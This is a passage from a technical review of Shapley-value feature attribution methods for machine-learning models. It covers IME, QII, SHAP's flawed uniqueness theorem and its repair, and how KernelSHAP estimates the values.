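Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the algorithm on 23 data sets: eight synthetic ones, 14 from a public repository and one from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. They used eight types of model: decision trees, Naive Bayes, support vector machines, neural networks, random forests, logistic regression and two kinds of boosting. The synthetic data sets had at most eight features, so they could calculate the exact scores and compare the estimates with them. About a thousand samples per feature gave a fairly small error, and with more than 10,000 the estimates were very close to the exact scores in every case.

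They ran the tests on an ordinary laptop. Explanations for the smaller data sets were almost instant, and most of the larger ones took less than a minute. The method was impractically slow on a heart-rhythm data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted Naive Bayes model took more than an hour. By their variance figures, this data set needed fewer samples in total than one with six features, so the time the model took to make each prediction was presumably a large part of the problem. They also doubted that anyone could understand an explanation with a hundred or more features.

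Other examples showed that the scores describe the model correctly even when the model is wrong. Logistic regression can't learn a parity rule, so IME gave all the features scores close to zero for a case from the parity data. A support vector machine had overfitted a data set in which all the features were irrelevant, and IME gave some of them substantial scores. For the Titanic passenger from the start of this report, a neural network predicted a lower chance of survival than Naive Bayes did. According to the scores, this was because the network gave a much larger penalty for travelling third class.

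These tests establish that the algorithm calculates what it should, but they provide little evidence about whether the scores help anyone. The 2010 paper's only evidence on that question is a remark that oncologists found such explanations very useful. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, ran a controlled experiment on 122 students, and the results suggested that the explanations improved the students' understanding of a model.

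### The 2013 version of IME

The 2013 paper also changed the underlying game. It defines the value of a coalition as the model's expected output given the known features, which is conditional removal. To make sampling feasible, it then assumes that the features are independent, so the absent features no longer depend on the known ones. Common values can count for more than rare ones, unlike in 2010. Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, summarise the method in the same way, with a conditional expectation in the definition and independence in the algorithm.

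This changes the attributions for model A. If the features are independent and each equals 1 in 60% of cases, both are 0 in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. The average output is then 0.84, which leaves 0.16 to divide, or 0.08 per feature.

On a linear model, the method gives the same scores that statisticians already used. A feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by the amount by which its value exceeds the average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example is the model 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1/3, the features score 1 and −1. These scores cancel out, so the prediction equals the average prediction of 4.

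To describe a model as a whole, Štrumbelj and Kononenko average the scores that a feature value receives across all cases that have it. If the features are independent, this average equals the change in the mean prediction when the feature is set to that value in every case. The order of joining stops mattering because mixing the values of two random cases produces another random case. In model A, x1 = 1 scores 0.08 when x2 = 1 and 0.28 when x2 = 0. Weighted by 60% and 40%, these average 0.16. Setting x1 to 1 in every case raises the mean prediction from 0.84 to 1, also by 0.16. The one-at-a-time approach therefore gives the right average here, although it fails on single predictions.

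They also made the sampling more efficient. They replaced ordinary random numbers with a sequence that covers the space more evenly, and they gave each new sample to the feature whose estimate would improve the most. As a result, a feature whose differences have four times the variance of another's gets about twice as many samples.

### QII: replacing inputs at random

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, starts with the example of a moving company that uses a classifier to decide whom to hire. Its inputs are age, gender, marital status, education and the ability to lift heavy weights. In the example, men are better at lifting on average, so gender correlates with the decisions whether or not the classifier uses it. Whether the classifier relies on gender or on lifting ability matters in law, since a company may be able to defend a lifting requirement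 as a business necessity.

To find out why the classifier approves 20% of women, an analyst replaces each woman's gender in the data with a random value. The number approved does not change. Doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%, so the classifier relies on lifting ability and not on gender. Random replacement can show this where correlations alone could not, because it breaks the link between an input and all the others.

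The general definition has two ingredients. One is the quantity of interest, Q, a number that describes how the system behaves on a given distribution of inputs. The other is the random replacement. Let X be an input from the population and U an independent second draw from the same population, and write $X_{-i}U_i$ for X with input i taken from U. The influence of i is

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

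Datta and colleagues work with several quantities of interest:

- The probability that the classifier returns 1 for a particular person.
- The probability that it returns the decision the person actually received. The influence of an input is then the chance that replacing it would change the decision.
- The share of a group, such as women, that gets a positive decision.
- The gap between that share and the share among everyone else.

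The first two quantities give local attributions, and the other two describe the treatment of groups. In US employment practice, the ratio of two groups' selection rates should be at least 80%. Datta and colleagues use the difference between the rates instead, because the ratio is unstable when few people get a positive decision.

### From single inputs to sets

Replacing one input at a time runs into the "1 OR 1" problem again. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich, and rejects someone young and poor. Replacing only the person's age or only their income leaves the decision unchanged, but replacing both could change it. Datta and colleagues found this problem in a classifier trained on US census data, where no single input had any influence on the decision for more than half of 19,537 people.

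They therefore define the influence of a set S as the change in Q when all the inputs in S are replaced together:

$$\iota(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S).$$

Set QII, ι(S), is the effect of replacing the inputs in a set S. Marginal QII is the extra effect of also replacing input i, ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S), and it usually varies with S. The Shapley value averages marginal QII over all orders of replacing the inputs.

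In this game a coalition consists of the inputs that are replaced, whereas in IME it consists of the inputs that are known. This does not affect the scores, because replacing inputs one at a time in any order is the same as revealing them in the reverse order, and each input makes the same difference either way. Every order has a reverse, so the averages over all orders are equal.

### What QII puts in place of an absent input

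There is some confusion about how QII replaces several inputs together. In their survey of removal-based methods, Covert and colleagues state that it draws each absent input independently from its own distribution. Under that reading, each feature of model A scores 0.08, as it does under the 2013 version of IME. QII may instead take all the replacements from one randomly chosen person, which preserves their correlations. The average output of model A is then the true population average of 0.72, and each feature scores 0.14.

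The correct value under the definition of Set QII is 0.14, because Datta and colleagues draw the replacements for S from the joint distribution of the features in S. When S contains both features of model A, that distribution gives (0, 0) a probability of 0.28, not 0.16. Their estimation method agrees with the definition, since it goes through the data set row by row and copies all the values for S from the same row.

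Their discussion of efficiency also supports this. They note that when Q is the probability of the decision a person received, the influences must add up to the share of the population with a different decision. For the case (1, 1) in model A, that share is 0.28, but separate draws would make the total 0.16.

The misreading may come from a looser sentence later in the same paper, which describes the replacements as drawn independently from the priors of the given input. For a single input there is no difference, and "independently" can mean independently of the person's own values. In this report's terms, QII uses marginal removal. Covert and colleagues list marginal removal separately, under the later method KernelSHAP.

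The table below gives the scores for the case (1, 1) under each rule. The scores in the 2009 row hold if each model matches its labels perfectly and the retrained classifiers learn the true frequencies.

| Method | How it treats absent features | Model A: x1, x2 | Model B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IME, 2009 | Retrains without them | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.30, 0.10 |
| IME, 2010 | Averages over all combinations equally | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.50, 0 |
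| IME, 2013 | Draws each one separately | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.40, 0 |
| QII | Draws them together from one person | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.40, 0 |

Datta and colleagues also allow other replacements. To explain why one person got a loan and another did not, they suggest replacing the first person's inputs with the second person's, which is a form of baseline removal.

### Why QII uses the Shapley value

Several rules could average the marginal influences, and Datta and colleagues chose the Shapley value because of Young's theorem. They argue that each of the theorem's axioms (symmetry, efficiency and strong monotonicity) makes sense for influence. To illustrate monotonicity, they describe a person who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently higher effect in one application, its score should be higher in that report.

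Datta, Sen and Zick reject additivity as a starting axiom. They argue that it makes little intuitive sense here because it would imply that multiplying Q by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant. But the Shapley value scales this way whichever axioms it is derived from.

Earlier work may explain their distrust. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), Datta, Datta and colleagues studied features that can take many values, and required that relabelling those values should not change any score. Combined with additivity and the null player axiom, this stronger form of symmetry forces every score to be zero. To see why, suppose a classifier returns 1 for exactly one input. By symmetry, feature i has the same score, c, whichever of its values that input contains. If we add up the classifiers for all the possible values of i, with the other features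 held fixed, the sum does not depend on i, so i must score zero in it. But by additivity, its score is c times the number of values, so c must be zero. Any classifier is a sum of such single-input classifiers, so by additivity all its scores are zero too. The result does not apply to QII, where the players are inputs that are either kept or replaced, because QII does not require scores to stay the same when keeping and replacing are swapped.

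Datta and colleagues consider the Banzhaf value as an alternative. It concentrates its weight on coalitions that contain about half the inputs, while the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. They think the Banzhaf value is more suitable if only large sets of inputs have much effect, and the Shapley value if small sets may matter as well. Instead of efficiency, the Banzhaf value satisfies a merging property, under which two inputs merged into one score the sum of their separate scores. They also discuss the Deegan–Packel index, which applies only when every coalition is worth 0 or 1. It counts only coalitions worth 1 that would drop to 0 if any one member left, and splits the credit for each equally among its members. They accept that the choice among these rules is a value judgement about which marginal contributions should count.

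### The income and policing experiments

Datta and colleagues tested QII on two invented applications with real data. One classifier predicts income from US census records and could help with credit decisions. The other uses a survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984 to predict whether someone has a history of arrests, and could help direct police visits. Its inputs are age, gender, race, region, smoking and drug use.

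They trained each type of classifier twice, once with gender as an input and once without. They then compared the correlation between gender and the decisions with the average QII of gender, which is the chance that replacing a person's gender changes the decision:

| | Income, with gender | Income, without | Arrests, with gender | Arrests, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | | | | |
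| Logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Support vector machine | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.260 |
| Decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.262 | 0.257 |
| Random forest | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.262 | 0.259 |
| **Average QII** | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.044 | 0 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Decision tree | 0.023 | 0 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.012 | 0 | 0.109 | 0 |

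The correlations barely change when gender is no longer an input, because the other inputs contain much of the same information. The zeros follow from the definition of QII, so they illustrate what it measures but are not evidence that it is a good measure. A classifier can have a score of zero for gender and still produce decisions that differ between men and women almost as much as when gender was an input.

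To find the inputs responsible for such differences, Datta and colleagues made the gap between groups the quantity of interest. In the income classifier, replacing marital status at random reduced the gap between the sexes by 0.09, more than the 0.07 from replacing sex itself. In the arrests classifier, replacing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so the classifier's use of drug history made its decisions less unequal, even though drug history correlates with race.

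They also planted discrimination to see whether QII would detect it. They assigned people to ZIP codes at random, and in a growing fraction of the ZIP codes they gave everyone in a protected group a negative decision. The influence of gender on the income decisions rose almost in proportion to that fraction, while that of marital status, originally the highest, fell.

All of these results use the influence of single inputs. Only the reports on individuals use the Shapley value, and they take longer to compute. With 37,000 samples, a report took about 7 seconds for logistic regression and 9 for a forest of decision trees, but 42 minutes for a support vector machine, which is slow to make predictions. Datta and colleagues chose the sample size to keep the error below 0.01 with 95% confidence. For that accuracy in the worst case, IME's formula gives almost the same number, about 38,000.

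Since the reports draw on other people's data, they could leak information about those people. Datta and colleagues showed that a small amount of random noise prevents this for most quantities of interest. The exception is the gap between groups when one group is small. For the 311 American Indian and Eskimo people in the income data, the noise exceeded 0.005, the researchers' threshold for a useful result, 8% of the time.

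Three reports on individuals, including "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y", illustrate the Shapley scores. Mr. X is a 23-year-old from Vietnam with capital gains of over $14,000, whom the classifier put in the low-income class. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have a low income, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin had counted against him. The scores instead pointed to his marital status, family relationship and education. The classifier also put Mr. Y in the low-income class. He had gains of over $41,000 and only a preschool education. The main factor was his work in farming and fishing, and his education counted for little.

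The policing classifier predicted that "Mr. Z" had a history of arrests, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. His race, year of birth and gender had the highest scores. Datta and colleagues conclude that the classifier was actively using race. This conclusion is sound, because marginal removal gives a positive score only to an input that can change the output. But if the developers deleted race from the inputs, its score would fall to zero, as it did for gender, even if the classifier then inferred race from the remaining inputs.

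## 2017: SHAP and its uniqueness theorem

A year after QII, Lundberg and Lee argued in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that methods with no apparent connection to game theory should use the Shapley value too. They proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and supported it with a theorem that only one set of scores has three desirable properties. The theorem is false as printed, but a repaired version is true. The paper became the best-known work in the field, with more than 29,000 citations by 2025 according to van Batenburg.

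### One form for six methods

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model that approximates the original model f around the case x. Its inputs, called simplified inputs, are M switches, each either 1 (on) or 0 (off). A function $h_x$ turns a setting z′ of the switches into an input for f. In a text, a switch might keep a word's count when on and set it to zero when off. In an image, turning a switch off might replace a patch of pixels with an average of its neighbours. The case itself corresponds to a setting x′, so $h_x(x') = x$.

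The explanation is additive if it has the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i .$$

Here φ₀ is a starting figure and φᵢ is the amount that switch i adds when it is on. Lundberg and Lee list six methods whose explanations take this form:

- LIME, from 2016, runs the model on a sample of switch settings and fits a linear model to the outputs, with more weight on settings close to the case. The φᵢ are the fitted coefficients.
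- DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network. It divides the difference between the output for x and the output for a reference input, which the user chooses.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through a network. It is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.
- Shapley regression values, from 2001, retrain the model on every subset of the features, as IME did in 2009.
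- Shapley sampling values are Lundberg and Lee's name for the 2013 version of IME.
- QII is the sixth.

Any M numbers and a starting figure define a function g, so every feature attribution is additive in this sense, even one that gives all features the same score. The fact that the six methods share this form is therefore less significant than it sounds. They differ in how they choose the numbers, which the definition does not restrict. The common form is useful because it lets Lundberg and Lee state one set of requirements for all six.

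### The definition of SHAP values

SHAP values are the Shapley values of a particular game, in which a coalition is worth the model's expected output given the values of its features:

$$v(S) = E[\,f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\,].$$

The starting figure φ₀ is the average output. In model B, which returns x1 and ignores x2, x2 alone has a value of 0.80 under this definition, so the SHAP values for the case (1, 1) are 0.30 for x1 and 0.10 for x2. IME produced the same scores in 2009 by retraining, whereas SHAP uses a single model. In model A, each feature scores 0.14.

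Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee offer two optional simplifications. The first assumes that the features are independent, which allows averaging over the absent features without regard to the present ones (marginal removal). The second also assumes that the model is linear, which allows setting each absent feature to its average and running the model once. For model B, both simplifications give 0.40 and 0 instead of 0.30 and 0.10, because its features are not independent.

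Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that Lundberg and Lee's axioms do not justify using conditional expectations.

### The three properties

Lundberg and Lee require the following:

- Local accuracy: $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i x'_i$, where φ₀ is the output with every switch off.
- Missingness: if $x'_i = 0$, then φᵢ = 0.
- Consistency: suppose that turning on switch i adds at least as much to the output of a model f′ as to the output of a model f, however the other switches are set. Then φᵢ is at least as large for f′ as for f.

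Local accuracy is efficiency with the starting value, φ₀, moved to the other side of the equation. It constrains the scores only because φ₀ is fixed. If φ₀ could vary, any scores would satisfy it, because φ₀ would make up the difference. Consistency is strong monotonicity applied to two models instead of two games.

Missingness has no counterpart among the axioms of game theory. It applies to a feature that was already absent from the case being explained, such as a failed measurement, whereas the similar null player axiom applies to a feature that is present but never changes the output. When a feature is absent, the term φᵢx′ᵢ is zero whatever φᵢ is, so local accuracy can't determine φᵢ, and missingness sets it to zero by convention. In most applications every switch is on for the case being explained, so missingness has no effect. Aaron Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how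 you handle external information*, drops the property because one can delete the switches that are off and explain the smaller problem that remains. Lundberg and Lee note that all six methods satisfy it.

### The missing axiom

According to the 2017 theorem, only one additive explanation has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee rely on Young's theorem, which requires efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Their 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, listed all three of Young's axioms. In 2017 they dropped symmetry and argued in a supplement that consistency makes it redundant.

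The fixed-order rule, which gives each feature its marginal contribution in one chosen order, is a counterexample. Its scores add up to the right total, and it can give zero to any feature that is off. It is also consistent, because each score is one of the feature's marginal contributions. If all of those contributions rise or stay the same, so does the score. Van Batenburg proves each of these points and shows that the rule breaks symmetry.

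Sundararajan and Najmi had published a similar counterexample by February 2020. Their model multiplies three independent features, each of which is rarely 1, and the case to explain is (1, 1, 1). If each feature is 1 in 1% of cases, the expected output rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, then 0.01, then 1 as the features are learned in order. The fixed-order rule gives 0.99 to the last feature and a total of 0.01 to the other two, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

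Van Batenburg and Fisher trace the mistake to the same step in the supplement, where the argument swaps two interchangeable features i and j. Consistency compares the scores of one feature in two models, so it can show that i's score stays the same after the swap, but not that i and j have equal scores. That conclusion also requires assuming that i's score after the swap equals j's score before it, so that renaming the features only renames the scores. Game theorists call this condition anonymity, and Fisher notes that it is stronger than symmetry, which the proof was meant to derive.

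Without symmetry, many rules satisfy the three properties. Fisher shows that any weighted average over the joining orders will do, and thinks that unequal weights can be useful. In an invented example, an analyst estimates the chance that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate starts at 0.10 and reaches 0.98 once the analyst knows that the worker has no cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a swab. Fever adds 0.10 if the analyst learns of it first, but only 0.03 straight after the swab result. In practice, staff usually check for fever and cough before they take a swab. The scores below follow from Fisher's probabilities:

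| Weights | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six orders equal | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |
| Only orders with the swab last | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0.830 |

Both rows add up to 0.88, apart from rounding.

Fisher also argues that symmetry has a weaker justification for features than for players. If one player costs more to recruit than another, a game theorist can subtract the cost from the team's earnings, and then the order of recruitment hardly matters. The cost of a feature such as a swab test can't be subtracted from the prediction, because the cost is in dollars and the prediction is a probability.

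Fisher left open whether every rule with the three properties is a weighted average over orders, but some are not. One counterexample adds 5 to the first feature's Shapley value and subtracts 5 from the second's, whatever the model. The total is unchanged, and consistency still holds because it compares a feature's scores in two models and the same constant is added in both. However, if the model ignores the first feature, this rule still gives it a score of 5. Young's axioms exclude the rule because they imply the null player axiom, but they need symmetry to do so. If the null player axiom, rather than symmetry, is added to Lundberg and Lee's properties and there are at least three features, Khmelnitskaya's 1999 result shows that the remaining rules are exactly the weighted averages over orders.

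### Repairing the theorem

Restoring symmetry in its original wording creates a new problem when some of the switches are off. Van Batenburg gives an example with two switches, where only the first is on in the case being explained. The model outputs 0 with both off, 1 with exactly one on and 2 with both on. The two switches always make the same difference, so symmetry requires equal scores. Missingness requires the second switch to score zero because it is off, so the first must score zero too. But the model's output for the case is 1 and the starting figure is 0, so local accuracy requires the first switch to score 1, and no explanation can meet all three conditions.

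The printed formula for the scores is wrong as well:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{z' \subseteq x'} \frac{|z'|!\,(M-|z'|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[\,f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i)\,\big].$$

Here $f_x(z')$ is the model's output when the switches are set to z′, and z′ \ i is the same setting with switch i off. The number of switches that are on in z′ is |z′|, and the sum covers every z′ whose "on" switches are also on in x′. The fraction is the weight for a coalition that does not yet include i, but in the bracket, z′ already includes i. Fisher reports that Lundberg and Lee list this mismatch as a typo in their errata.

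The formula also uses an M that counts all the switches, while its sum uses only those that are on in the case being explained. Van Batenburg's example has three switches, with the third one off. The first two are worth 1 each alone and 2 together, so each should score 1. The formula gives them 1/2 each, for a total of 1 instead of 2. Correcting only the typo in the weights still gives 1/2 each.

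The corrected theorem limits everything to the features that are present. Let A be the set of switches that are on in x′ and k their number. Van Batenburg replaces two of the conditions:

- Restricted symmetry: if i and j are both in A, and $f_x(S \cup \{i\}) = f_x(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition S of other members of A, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Restricted consistency: the same as consistency, except that switch i has to add at least as much in f′ as in f only for coalitions inside A.

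Together with local accuracy and missingness, these conditions determine a single explanation. Features outside A score zero, and each feature in A scores

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A,\; i \in S} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(k-|S|)!}{k!}\,\big[\,f_x(S) - f_x(S \setminus \{i\})\,\big].$$

The proof turns the model into a game among the members of A, with v(S) = f_x(S) − f_x(∅). If two models produce the same game, each feature has the same marginal contributions in both, so by restricted consistency it has the same score in both. The scores therefore depend only on the game. Local accuracy and missingness become efficiency, restricted symmetry becomes symmetry, and restricted consistency becomes strong monotonicity. By Young's theorem, only the Shapley value satisfies these three properties, so the scores must be the game's Shapley values.

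Van Batenburg restricted consistency on the principle that absent features should not matter. Uniqueness doesn't depend on this restriction. Young's induction also works with the original condition, because one can change a model's outputs for coalitions inside A without changing its other outputs.

For Young's theorem to apply, every possible game must come from some model. Van Batenburg ensures this by assuming that different switch settings lead to different inputs, so a model can return any number for each setting. SHAP's own definition does not quite fit this assumption because, as Fisher notes, a conditional expectation is an average over many inputs rather than the output for one. If two features always have the same value, knowing one is the same as knowing both, so conditional expectations can't produce every game. The Shapley formula still satisfies the axioms in such cases, but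 proving that no other formula does would need a further argument.

### What follows for LIME and DeepLIFT

Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Once the theorem is corrected to assume symmetry, such a method might violate only symmetry.

LIME violates local accuracy on the model "x1 AND x2", where 0 means a feature is off. Its linear explanation has three adjustable numbers to fit the four outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all four settings have equal weight, the best fit has an intercept of −0.25 and a score of 0.5 for each feature, so it gives 0.75 at (1, 1) instead of 1. Other finite weights change the size of the error but can't remove it. DeepLIFT's scores do add up, since its rules require them to sum to the difference from the reference output. If they differ from the Shapley values of the same game, they must violate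 consistency or symmetry.

The theorem only compares explanations that use the same $h_x$, so it doesn't establish that SHAP values are the right scores for either method to report. If LIME fills in missing patches of an image with neighbouring colours, the theorem singles out the Shapley values of that game, which need not equal the SHAP values defined by conditional expectations. A user can also reject one of the properties, such as local accuracy. LIME aims for a good approximation around a case, and someone who wants that may not mind a small error at the case itself. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, thought local accuracy seemed too restrictive.

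The choice of method makes a practical difference. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared LIME with the Shapley values on two decision trees. The two methods gave scores of noticeably different sizes for the tree that used only 3 of 100 features, and they disagreed on the direction of some effects for the tree that used all ten of its features.

For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them using DeepLIFT's backward pass. The axioms hold for each component but not always for the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product of three features, all equal to 1, with a reference value of 0 for each. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 and then by x3, Deep SHAP gives x3 half the credit and the others a quarter each. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets half. Both networks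 compute the same function, whose Shapley values are a third for each feature.

### The comparison with human judgements

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. They assumed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a good explanation should agree with the explanations given by people who understand the model. They described two simple models to participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to divide each model's output among its inputs.

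Thirty people saw a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. They had to explain a score of 2. Either symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second. Averaging the two gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1.

The other 52 people read about three men who took a quiz and together earned $1 for each question the best scorer answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5. Either of the first two could have earned the first $4 alone, so the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Only the first man could have earned the last dollar, so he receives $3, the second $2 and the third nothing.

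Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They compared the methods with the most common answer in each group, which does not show how many participants gave that answer. The sickness question is also a weak test of the Shapley value. The two symptoms are interchangeable, so every rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry, including an equal split, gives each a score of 1. The quiz question is more demanding, but it is about sharing money among people, the kind of problem cooperative game theory was made for. Neither question tests whether the scores help someone predict what a model will do or find a fault in it.

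A reviewer for NIPS accepted that SHAP matched human intuition perfectly in both cases, but objected that Lundberg and Lee had chosen them to favour SHAP. The reviewer's counterexample was a filter in an image network that outputs zero unless its input is close enough to a pattern. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, whereas SHAP can give positive scores to the pixels that fit the pattern and negative scores to the rest. The function "x1 AND x2" is a two-pixel version of this filter. If each pixel is independently 1 half the time, the average output is 0.25. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the output is 0, and the SHAP values are 0.125 for x1 and −0.375 for x2. These scores explain why the output is below average, rather than why it is zero. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns.

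Lundberg and Lee's last experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose 20% of the pixels to mask in an image of an 8, then measured how far the masking moved the network towards classifying it as a 3. Over 20 random images, a version of DeepLIFT revised to approximate Shapley values more closely did better than the original. The comparison with SHAP and LIME is less direct, because SHAP and LIME explained the network's output while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of an earlier layer.

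## 2017 to 2026: how the SHAP variants compute their values

The Shapley formula gives every coalition's value a non-zero weight, so a change in any of the 2ⁿ values changes the scores. Without some knowledge of the game's structure, a program has to evaluate them all. Under marginal removal, each coalition's value is an average over background rows, which are cases from the data used to fill in the absent features. With 20 features and 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes more than 100 million runs of the model. Exact computation is still manageable for small games. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) scores 11 modules of a neural network exactly from 2,048 coalitions, but switches to sampling when there are many more players.

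*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) classifies 24 algorithms by their removal rule and by how they avoid exponential computation. Algorithms that use the same game estimate the same values and differ only in speed and error. KernelSHAP can estimate the values for any game. Other variants change the game. TreeSHAP has two versions with different removal rules, and LossSHAP changes the quantity being divided among the features.

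### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It obtains the Shapley values as the coefficients of a linear regression in which each data point is a coalition. The regression predicts v(S) by adding up a number φᵢ for each feature in S. It chooses the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \pi(S)\Big[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

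subject to two constraints:

$$\phi_0 = v(\emptyset), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

The weight π(S) is called the Shapley kernel. It is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so constraints force the regression to fit those two exactly. Among the others, the kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

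For a three-feature case, take a model that returns 4x₁ + 6x₁x₂ and ignores x₃. All three features equal 1, and an absent feature counts as 0. The coalition values are:

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

With three features, the kernel is 1/3 for all six coalitions in the sum, so the weights have no effect on the solution. The scores must add up to 10, so the prediction for {2,3} is 10 − φ₁, and its error is φ₁ − 10. Rewriting the other two pairs in the same way turns the sum of squared errors into

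$$(\phi_1-4)^2 + (\phi_1-10)^2 + \phi_2^2 + (\phi_2-6)^2 + 2\phi_3^2.$$

Each feature now has its own terms. The best φ₁ is 7, halfway between 4 and 10. The best φ₂ is 3, halfway between 0 and 6, and the best φ₃ is 0. These scores already add up to 10, and they are the Shapley values.

The constraint changes the values more in the dragon game. The midpoints are 200 for the fighter, 300 for the wizard and 50 for the bard. They add up to 550, which is 450 less than the 1,000 coins the party won. The regression therefore adds 150 to each midpoint, which gives the Shapley values of 350, 450 and 200.

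### Why the regression gives the Shapley value

Compare two features, i and j. Suppose φᵢ rises slightly and φⱼ falls by the same amount, so that the total stays fixed. This changes the predictions only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features. These coalitions form pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither feature. Both members of a pair have the same size and therefore the same weight. At the best fit, no such shift reduces the squared error, which requires

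$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{\sum_T \pi(T\cup\{i\})\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\big]}{\sum_T \pi(T\cup\{i\})}.$$

The gap between the two scores is thus a weighted average of the difference it makes to have i in a coalition instead of j. The kernel can also be written as

$$\pi(S) = \frac{1}{n\binom{n-2}{|S|-1}}.$$

There are $\binom{n-2}{|T|}$ coalitions T of each size, so every size has the same total weight in this average.

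The Shapley formula produces the same average. Write t for the size of T. The value v(T ∪ {i}) raises i's score when i joins T, and lowers j's score when j joins T ∪ {i}. In the gap between the two scores, its weight is therefore

$$\frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!} + \frac{(t+1)!\,(n-t-2)!}{n!} = \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}.$$

Multiplying this by the number of coalitions of size t gives 1/(n − 1) for every size. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore give the same gap between any two features. They also give the same total, so each feature gets the same score from both.

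Lundberg and Lee's proof was incomplete, and van Batenburg gives a full one using matrices. While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee found that econometrics already had an equivalent result. Any positive weights that depend only on a coalition's size give scores that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity. By Shapley's theorem, if these scores differ from Shapley values, they must violate the null player axiom.

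### Sampling error

The full regression still needs every coalition. KernelSHAP saves time by sampling coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel and fitting an ordinary regression to the sample.

In the three-feature example, suppose the sample consists of {1}, {2} and {1,2}. The regression then fits φ₁ as closely as possible to 4 and the other two scores to 0, while keeping the total at 10. These targets add up to only 4, so the remaining 6 is split equally, and the scores are 6, 2 and 2. Efficiency still holds because the regression enforces it, but the feature that the model doesn't use has a score of 2. Scores can therefore contain large sampling errors even when they add up to the correct total.

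Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured these errors on a prediction of income from census data. Nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, as it does for IME. They suggest stopping the sampling when the largest standard deviation among the scores is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Chen and colleagues warn that the feature ranking may still change after that point.

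Covert and Lee also derived a provably unbiased version, but on four data sets it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original. The original benefits from fitting the game first, so its estimates are exact for an exactly additive game once the sample contains enough different coalitions.

Covert and Lee gained much more from a simpler change: whenever they drew a coalition, they also used its complement, the coalition of all the other features. This paired sampling reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, with an average of 9. In the three-feature example, the two pairs {1}, {2,3} and {2}, {1,3} are enough to recover the exact scores of 7, 3 and 0.

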